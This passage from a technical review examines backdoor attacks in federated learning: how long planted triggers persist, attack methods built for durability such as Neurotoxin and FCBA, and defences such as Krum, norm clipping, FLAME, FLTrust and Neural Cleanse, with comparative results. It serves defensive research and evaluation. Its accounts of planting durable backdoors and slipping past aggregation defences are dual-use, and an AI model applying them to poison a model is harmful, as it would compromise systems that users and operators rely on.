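The higher server learning rate strengthened Dao and colleagues' fixed pattern during the attack, but it also made the model forget the backdoor sooner afterwards. At the lower rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to form and lasted longer.

Both effects follow from the averaging formula, in which $\eta$ multiplies malicious and honest updates alike. In the toy example, honest clients lower the trigger's weight by 0.01 per round when $\eta$ is 1. If a model replacement has raised the weight to 0.491, they need about 50 rounds to bring it back to zero. When $\eta$ is 0.1, they lower it by only 0.001 per round and need about 500 rounds, but the attacker has to use a scaling factor of 100 instead of 10. A lower $\eta$ does not make a single unscaled update last longer, because it shrinks that update by the same factor as the honest ones. The update raises the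 weight to 0.041 when $\eta$ is 1 and to 0.0041 when $\eta$ is 0.1, and honest training removes either in about four rounds.

Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. They base this on one kind of attack, and an operator would also have to check how the change affects ordinary learning.

### Why honest training erases a pattern it never sees

The measurements show that the backdoor does not last forever, even though honest clients have no stamped images that would teach the model to stop associating the checkerboard with "bird". In the simplified gradient calculation from the section on the grid trigger, the checkerboard feature is exactly zero on clean images, so honest training would never change its weight and the backdoor would be permanent. Something must therefore weaken the backdoor indirectly.

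One explanation, which Dao and colleagues propose but did not test, is that the model has memorised a link between one specific pattern and the target class, while honest training keeps strengthening the links between natural features and the correct labels. In the earlier example with class scores, the trigger added 11 to the "bird" score, which overcame the true class's lead of 10. If further honest training raises that lead to 12, the model again correctly classifies a dog image stamped with the trigger, although the trigger still adds 11.

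Liu and colleagues have indirect evidence for it. They used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data on a plane, to plot the model's features for 20 clean and 20 stamped images of the digit 3. The two groups were clearly separate right after the split-trigger attack. They merged as honest training continued, which suggests that the model was again treating the stamped digits as ordinary 3s. The plots cannot show whether the natural features had grown stronger or the trigger's effect had weakened, and t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully.

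Shared weights may also explain why the backdoor fades. A filter that detects the checkerboard probably also responds a little to edges and textures in clean photographs, so honest clients change it when they train on their own data and accidentally damage the detector. This is conjecture for images, but it fits results from text models, where it is easier to tell which weights honest clients leave alone. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model, 94% of the weights belonged to individual words, and each client changed only those for words in its own data. Backdoors with rare trigger sentences lasted longer than those with common ones. Dao and colleagues' scaled-up attacks on two text models kept an ASR above 95% for 200 rounds after poisoning stopped.

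Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that clean images never use. Its effect is probably small. With a learning rate of 0.1, a common decay setting of 0.0005 and 16 steps per round, an unused weight would shrink by about 8% over 100 rounds.

Researchers often compare this process to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old task while it learns a new one, but the comparison does not explain why it happens. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a remedy from research on catastrophic forgetting, a penalty on changes to weights that matter for an earlier task, and it did not improve their results. A lower learning rate during the attacker's own training did make the backdoor last longer.

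The amount of clean training matters too. Lian and colleagues trained their backdoored ResNet-18 for five passes on 100 clean images, which lowered the ASR only from 87.0% to 86.0%, whereas a hundred honest rounds had lowered it to 53.2%. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed a backdoor by clean training with 2,000 images and a special learning-rate schedule, but only one of 20 clients had planted it. They argue that removal depends on how far the malicious updates are from the honest ones. A small deviation takes few steps to undo, while a large one is harder to remove but makes the update stand out. If they are right, an attacker cannot easily make a backdoor both inconspicuous and durable.

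### Attacks designed to last

In Liu and colleagues' full combination attack (FCBA), 14 clients train on different combinations of trigger pieces. Its retention figures are among the highest published. Liu and colleagues compared it with Xie and colleagues' four-client split attack, using scaled-up updates for both. The table gives the ASR after 120 honest rounds.

| Dataset | FCBA, 14 clients | Split trigger, 4 clients |
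|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB (16 most common classes) | 57.8% | 1.0% |

Much of the advantage probably comes from the ten additional attackers, as the previous section explained. The absolute figures also partly reflect the setting, because Liu and colleagues attacked late in training and used a server learning rate of 0.1, both of which the experiments above link to slower forgetting. The same backdoors might fade considerably faster on a server that applies the full average.

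Other methods try to place the backdoor where honest training will not disturb it. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) restrict the attack to weights that change little during training, expecting that later honest updates will rarely overwrite them. They report that this doubled the durability of existing backdoors across ten image and text tasks. *Chameleon* (2023) instead adapts the features of poisoned images to related clean images. It does this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to place chosen images close together or far apart in its feature space.

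Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon with the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, both when the malicious clients shared one dataset and when they had separate data. They found that the benefit of both methods depends on whether the data is shared. Attackers with separate data choose different weights under Neurotoxin and train different feature extractors under Chameleon. Dao and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the combined backdoor then spreads over more of the network and overlaps more with the parts that honest clients use.

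Lian and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin for a single attacker and found no improvement on any of six combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR was 8.3 points lower than for an ordinary attacker at the end of the attack and 3.8 points lower after 100 honest rounds. Based on average ASRs, the backdoor kept 31% of its initial ASR with Neurotoxin and 33% without it. Lian and colleagues caution that their version may perform worse than the tuned original because it estimated the honest clients' update direction from the previous change in the shared model.

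## Which defences stop the standard attack

Honest training removes a fixed-pattern backdoor slowly, and only after the attackers have left, so an operator who wants protection sooner has to add a defence. Defences differ mainly in what they inspect, which determines what they need from the server or the clients.

| What the defence inspects | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between updates | Krum, Multi-Krum | Each client's update |
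| Size of each update | Norm clipping | Each client's update |
| Groups of similar updates | FLAME | Each client's update |
| Agreement with a trusted update | FLTrust | Each client's update, and clean images on the server |
| The finished model | Neural Cleanse | Clean, labelled images |
| Client images before training | FL-PBM | Protected software on every client |

Krum, norm clipping, FLAME and FLTrust conflict with secure aggregation, so an operator who uses one of them gives up some of the clients' privacy.

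### Distances between updates

Krum replaces the average with a single client's update, the one that lies closest to its neighbours. For each of the $K$ updates in a round, the server computes a score

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \|\Delta_k - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_k$ contains the $K - f - 2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_k$, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients that the operator wants to tolerate. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

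In the toy example from the first section, nine honest clients moved a weight by −0.01 and the malicious client moved it by +0.50. With $f = 1$, each score covers an update's seven nearest neighbours. An honest update scores 0, because all seven are identical to it, and the malicious update scores 7 × 0.51² = 1.82. The server therefore picks an honest update, which does not strengthen the trigger's effect.

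Krum discards nine of ten updates, which lowers clean accuracy. When Dao and colleagues trained models without any attacker, clean accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging and 68.2% with Krum. Multi-Krum reduces this loss by averaging several low-scoring updates.

Multi-Krum worked well against fixed patterns on CIFAR-10 in two studies. In the tests of Dao and colleagues, it caught 83% of the malicious updates and left an ASR of 12.2%, but they unrealistically gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round. Lian and colleagues didn't provide this number. Their version always dropped two of the ten updates, let through only 5.2% of the malicious ones and left an ASR of 9.4%.

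Qin and colleagues found the opposite with their blended trigger. Multi-Krum kept seven of ten updates and failed to stop the attack, while Krum weakened it but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Their single attacker changed only its data, so its updates may have looked more like those of honest clients. They did not repeat this test with the grid trigger.

### The size of an update

Norm clipping shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a limit $c$ and leaves the rest alone:

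$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

In the toy example, clipping at a limit of 0.50 cuts the scaled-up update from +5.00 to +0.50, so the shared weight rises to only 0.041 instead of 0.491. If the client sends an update of +0.50 to begin with, clipping doesn't change it.

A lower limit would also shrink ordinary malicious updates, but honest ones too. In Qin and colleagues' blended-trigger test, a limit of 1 gave no protection, and a limit of 0.5 reduced both the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

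Some servers add random noise after clipping to weaken whatever remains of the backdoor. Lian and colleagues measured how much this noise lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attacker. The loss was 16.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.005, 2.1 points with 0.001, and 0.8 points with 0.0005. They chose 0.0005, which left an attack success rate of 71.5%, compared with 87.0% without a defence.

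### Why Krum and norm clipping trade places

The two attack schedules that Dao and colleagues tested give opposite rankings of the defences. The table shows results for their fixed 5×5 pattern on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from separate training runs without an attacker, and they do not name the dataset for those runs.

| Combining rule | Multi-shot ASR | Best round | Lifespan (rounds) | Single-shot ASR | Clean accuracy |
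|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 | 23.3% | 68.9% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 | 100.0% | 10.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 | 0.0% | 27.9% |

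The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. RFA finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. FoolsGold reduces the influence of updates that resemble each other, and the robust learning rate reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction.

Norm clipping stops the single-shot attack because that attack depends on scaling. Multi-shot attackers do not scale their updates, so clipping changes them little.

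Krum does well against the multi-shot attack because it selects a malicious update only if that update is the most typical one in the round. Dao and colleagues attribute its failure against the single-shot attack to the scaled updates being far from the honest ones but closer to each other. This can make Krum choose a malicious update only if the attackers fill much of the round. With ten updates and $f = 1$, a malicious update has seven malicious neighbours only if at least eight of the ten clients are malicious. With $f = 3$, six malicious clients are enough. When Krum chooses a malicious update, no honest updates dilute it.

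Krum failed against the scaled attack on CIFAR-10, but on FEMNIST, where each round has 30 clients, it held the single-shot attack to an ASR of only 0.6%. This success with fixed patterns does not extend to optimised triggers. IBA still reached an ASR of 100% under Krum, which is unsurprising because its trigger can fool a model before any poisoning.

### Why some defended runs did worse than plain averaging

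In the multi-shot test, the median, the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold all ended with a higher ASR than FedAvg. This does not show that these rules help the attacker, because the runs may have used different server learning rates. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for every method that has one, but they do not list those methods or give the rate for the FedAvg run in the table.

A lower rate makes a backdoor form more slowly and last longer, and the table shows this pattern. FedAvg and the median have almost the same average ASR, but the backdoor peaked at 70.5% and lasted 263 rounds under FedAvg, while under the median it peaked at 90.9% and lasted 6 rounds. Norm clipping resembles FedAvg, while the trimmed mean and FoolsGold resemble the median. If FedAvg and norm clipping ran at 0.1 and the others applied each result in full, much of the apparent harm would come from this setting.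 The FEMNIST results fit this explanation less well, because the backdoor was stronger and lasted longer under RFA than under FedAvg.

A filter can also help the attacker by removing honest updates. Under FLAME, the attack success rate was still 84.2%. The server missed 88.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. By a rough calculation, it discarded about four honest updates in each round with an attacker. If this leaves one malicious update among six instead of ten, that update's weight in the average rises from 10% to about 17%.

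FoolsGold may have suffered from a similar effect. It relies on malicious updates being more alike than honest ones, but these attackers held different data, and each round included only one of them on average. Low clean accuracy made both FoolsGold (10.2%) and the robust learning rate (27.9%) unusable in any case.

The starting models also differed, because Dao and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model for 300 rounds with the defence on before each attack, so that it could adapt to the new rule. A fair test of whether a defence backfires would use the same server learning rate throughout and report how many honest and malicious updates the server accepted.

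### Clusters and a trusted reference

In FLAME, the server first groups the clients' models by the angles between them, using a clustering method called HDBSCAN. It keeps the largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients, and rejects the rest. It then clips the remaining updates to the median size, averages them, and adds noise to the result. The clustering is meant to remove obvious backdoors so that a small amount of noise is enough to counter any that remain.

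FLTrust gives the server a reference of its own. The server trains the current model on a small set of clean images and obtains a trusted update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score based on how well the two updates agree in direction:

$$T_k = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

The score is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle or anything beyond it. The server rescales every client's update to the size of its own and takes a weighted average:

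$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

If nine honest clients each score 0.3 and one malicious client scores 0.1, the malicious update gets a weight of 0.1 / 2.8, or 3.6%, instead of the 10% it would get under equal weighting, and the attacker gains nothing by scaling it up.

Lian and colleagues tested these defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and four malicious clients. The acceptance rates and clean accuracies are for attackers who used the whole four-bar trigger.

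| Defence | ASR, whole trigger | ASR, one bar per client | Malicious updates accepted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 86.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 84.5% |

The clean accuracy without a defence comes from a repeat of the same experiment. FLAME reduced clean accuracy the most, by about four points. FLTrust caused no measurable loss here, even though it accepted most of the malicious updates, presumably because it gave them little weight. However, it needs 100 clean images on the server. Dao and colleagues excluded FLTrust from their tests because they consider such data incompatible with the privacy that federated learning promises. Volunteers or a public dataset could supply the images, but the images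 would have to resemble the clients' data.

Splitting the trigger did not help attackers get past Multi-Krum, FLAME or FLTrust. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all three defences reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 3%, whether the trigger was split or whole. These figures do not cover attacks designed to defeat particular defences, which researchers have also published.

### Two very different results for FLAME

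With FLAME, the attack success rate was 84.2% in one study and 27.7% in the other, although both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the data split similarly among 100 clients.

| | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 10 | 4 |
| Poisoned images per batch of 64 | 20 | 5 |
| Average poisoned share of a round | 3.1% | 0.31% |
| Expected malicious updates | 300 | 80 |
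| Malicious updates accepted by FLAME | 88.5% | 21.8% |
| ASR without a defence | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| ASR with FLAME | 84.2% | 27.7% |

Multiplying the expected number of malicious updates by the acceptance rate gives about 265 accepted malicious updates in one study and 17 in the other, a ratio of 15. The first study's larger number of attackers and rounds contributes a factor of nearly 4, and its higher acceptance rate contributes another factor of about 4. Its attackers also trained on batches with four times as many poisoned images.

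The server rejected far fewer of the heavily poisoned updates, even though more poison should make an update more unusual and easier to reject. The budget therefore does not explain the acceptance rates. Local training is one possible explanation. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, the attackers made six passes over their data while honest clients made two, which probably made the attackers' updates stand out.

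How a defence is coded may also affect how well it works. ResNet-18 contains batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the values that pass through them, and a program can easily treat these averages as weights by mistake. Lian and colleagues did this in their first version, and all 20 FLAME runs with ResNet-18 broke down within eight rounds. After they excluded the running averages from the comparisons, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%, and the ASR under Multi-Krum fell. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME is also sensitive to its clustering settings, and that poor settings can make it reject honest updates.

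No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so neither figure measures how well FLAME works in general. The acceptance rate is more useful to an evaluator because it shows whether the filter detected the attack.

### Searching the finished model for a shortcut

An all-to-one backdoor has a weakness in the model itself, separate from the clients' updates. Making a clean model classify every image as a bird requires changing a large part of each image, because dogs, ships and lorries must all be made to look like birds. In a backdoored model, adding one small patch to any of these images is enough. The smallest change that moves every image into the target class is therefore at most the size of the attacker's trigger.

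Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this shortcut into a test. For each class $t$, the defender searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that send clean images to that class while covering as few pixels as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(t,\ g((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p)\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here $g$ is the model, and the images come from the defender's clean data. The expression inside $g$ is the formula an attacker uses to stamp a trigger. The loss favours patterns that work as triggers, and the $\lambda$ term penalises large masks.

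The defender now has one reconstructed trigger per class and checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose the mask size is 12 for "bird" and 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110 for the other nine classes. The median is 93.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Multiplying 7.5 by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, gives 11.1. "Bird" lies 81.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 81.5 / 11.1 = 7.3. Wang and colleagues treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

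In the main tests of Neural Cleanse, all six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models stayed below 2. The method also reconstructed small patches closely. For a white 4×4 square on MNIST, which covers 16 pixels, it found a trigger of size 12.0 in the same place. It also worked for checkerboards on traffic signs. It doesn't need individual client updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation, but someone has to supply clean, labelled images. The computation takes longer with more classes, and took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

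Neural Cleanse is weaker when the trigger does not work on every class. For a source-specific backdoor, the defender has to repeat the search for each pair of source and target classes, which worked on MNIST. The method can also miss large triggers, because their masks are no longer unusually small compared with those for clean classes. On traffic signs, this happened when the square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Neural Cleanse also failed against one trigger with several targets in the centralised experiments described earlier.

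### Repairing the model

A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can use it to retrain the model. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one pass. On traffic signs, this cut the ASR from 97.4% to 0.1% and clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%, the largest accuracy loss in their tests. Training on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% for all four models with BadNets-style patches.

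A federated server rarely has a tenth of the training data. Lian and colleagues repeated the repair on federated CIFAR-10 models with only 100 clean images and five passes:

| Network and bar layout | Trigger in training | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | Whole | 87.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-18, close together | One bar per client | 86.4% | 11.7% | 85.9% | 78.4% |
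| ResNet-18, in the corners | Whole | 85.7% | 35.4% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | One bar per client | 92.7% | 58.4% | 85.8% | 80.3% |
| VGG-11, close together | Whole | 81.1% | 27.7% | 82.4% | 72.8% |
| VGG-11, close together | One bar per client | 75.4% | 19.0% | 81.9% | 73.2% |

The repair weakened every backdoor but removed none completely, and it lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 to 9.6 points. Most of this loss probably comes from training on so few images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, which barely weakened the backdoor, also reduced accuracy by about five points, and fine-pruning did no better.

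The corner layout was the hardest to repair. After repair, the split trigger kept an ASR of 58.4%, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger in the same positions. Its lead grew from 7.1 points before repair to 23.0 points after, and it led in all five runs. The search itself succeeded, since the reconstructed trigger reached its target at least 99% of the time on every model.

It is not known why the split version survives better. The repair may weaken each bar without removing it, so that the four bars can still change the prediction together but not alone. The measurements are consistent with this, since the best single bar reached only 11.2% after the repair while all four together reached 58.4%. Lian and colleagues had feared that a repair might disable the whole trigger and leave one bar working, but this did not happen in any model.

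### Screening images on the client

The most direct approach is to find the stamped images before anyone trains on them. The server cannot do this, but software on the client can. In FL-PBM, Wehbi and colleagues have each client examine its images one class at a time:

1. The software temporarily adds a harmless pattern of its own to all images with the same label, which gives the comparison a common baseline.
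2. It reduces each image to a few numbers that capture the main differences within the class (principal component analysis).
3. It sorts the images into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious, provided that the groups are clearly separate.
4. It removes the harmless pattern and deletes the suspicious images.
5. It works out which pixels the deleted images had in common, and blurs those pixels in the remaining images that most resemble them.

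The tests used traffic signs with a half-transparent triangle in the corner, and malicious clients made up 30% of each round. The method cut the attack success rate by up to 95% relative to FedAvg and kept clean accuracy above 90% in most experiments. The tests did not include a checkerboard, though an opaque patch that is identical on every image should be easier to separate than a transparent one.

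The rule that treats the smaller group as poisoned could fail against the standard attack. Suppose 10% of a client's images are birds, and the attacker stamps 31% of all the client's images and labels them "bird". About 82% of the images labelled "bird" then carry the trigger, so the method would treat the stamped images as normal and delete the real birds. In the traffic-sign tests, the attackers poisoned only part of the source class, which would normally leave the stamped images in the minority. Evaluators should therefore test the method with all-to-one relabelling at the usual poison ratios.

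The images never leave the device, so the method sacrifices little privacy. A malicious client could skip the screening, so Wehbi and colleagues run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose programs the device's owner cannot alter. Every client would need suitable hardware, and the training would have to use the screened data. Ordinary software would be enough against an attacker who can only add pictures to someone else's phone.

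### Keeping part of the model on the client

Personalised training gives each client its own version of the model. Qin and colleagues found that this protects against the grid only if clients keep part of the network private. FedRep clients share the feature extractor but not the last layer, and FedBN clients share everything except the batch-normalisation layers. FedRep kept the grid's ASR below 10%, and FedBN kept it below 20% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

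Under FedRep, the shared feature extractor still learns to recognise the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the shared features, most stamped images formed a single cluster. But the honest clients' last layers never learned to connect that cluster with "truck", because only the attacker's data labelled stamped images that way and the attacker's last layer stayed on its own device.

FedBN's protection depends on differences between clients. When all clients had the same mix of classes, their private layers became similar, and FedBN no longer stopped the blended trigger on ResNet-18. An operator cannot rely on FedBN without knowing how much its clients differ.

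These results led to Simple-Tuning, which an operator can add after ordinary training. Each client resets the last layer of the finished model to random values and trains it for ten passes on its own data, with the rest of the network frozen. The table gives results for the grid trigger on CIFAR-10. In the column without a reset, clients continued training the existing last layer.

| Network and training method | ASR before | ASR without a reset | ASR with Simple-Tuning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with Simple-Tuning |
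|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FedAvg | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Small network, FedAvg | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-18, Ditto | 85.1% | 86.2% | 38.9% | 76.5% | 80.8% |
| Small network, Ditto | 71.2% | 72.6% | 5.6% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

Resetting the last layer is essential because training on a client's clean images would not remove the old layer's link between the trigger and "truck". A new layer learns all its connections from the client's own data. Some of the backdoor remained on ResNet-18, perhaps because the extractor produced similar features for stamped images and trucks.

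Part of the improvement may come from the uneven data rather than from removing the backdoor. A client with almost no trucks will train a last layer that rarely predicts "truck" for any image, with or without the trigger. The same effect could explain why clean accuracy rose in three of the four cases, since Qin and colleagues tested each client's model on that client's own test images. That gain in accuracy would not carry over to a phone whose owner photographs different things.

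*Bad-PFL* (2025) later challenged the idea that personalised training is safe, with an attack aimed specifically at such methods.

Personalised training needs no clean data on the server. It also needs no access to individual updates, so it works with secure aggregation. However, the operator no longer has one finished model to distribute. A new client needs its own labelled images to train a last layer, and a client with only a few images will get a poor one.
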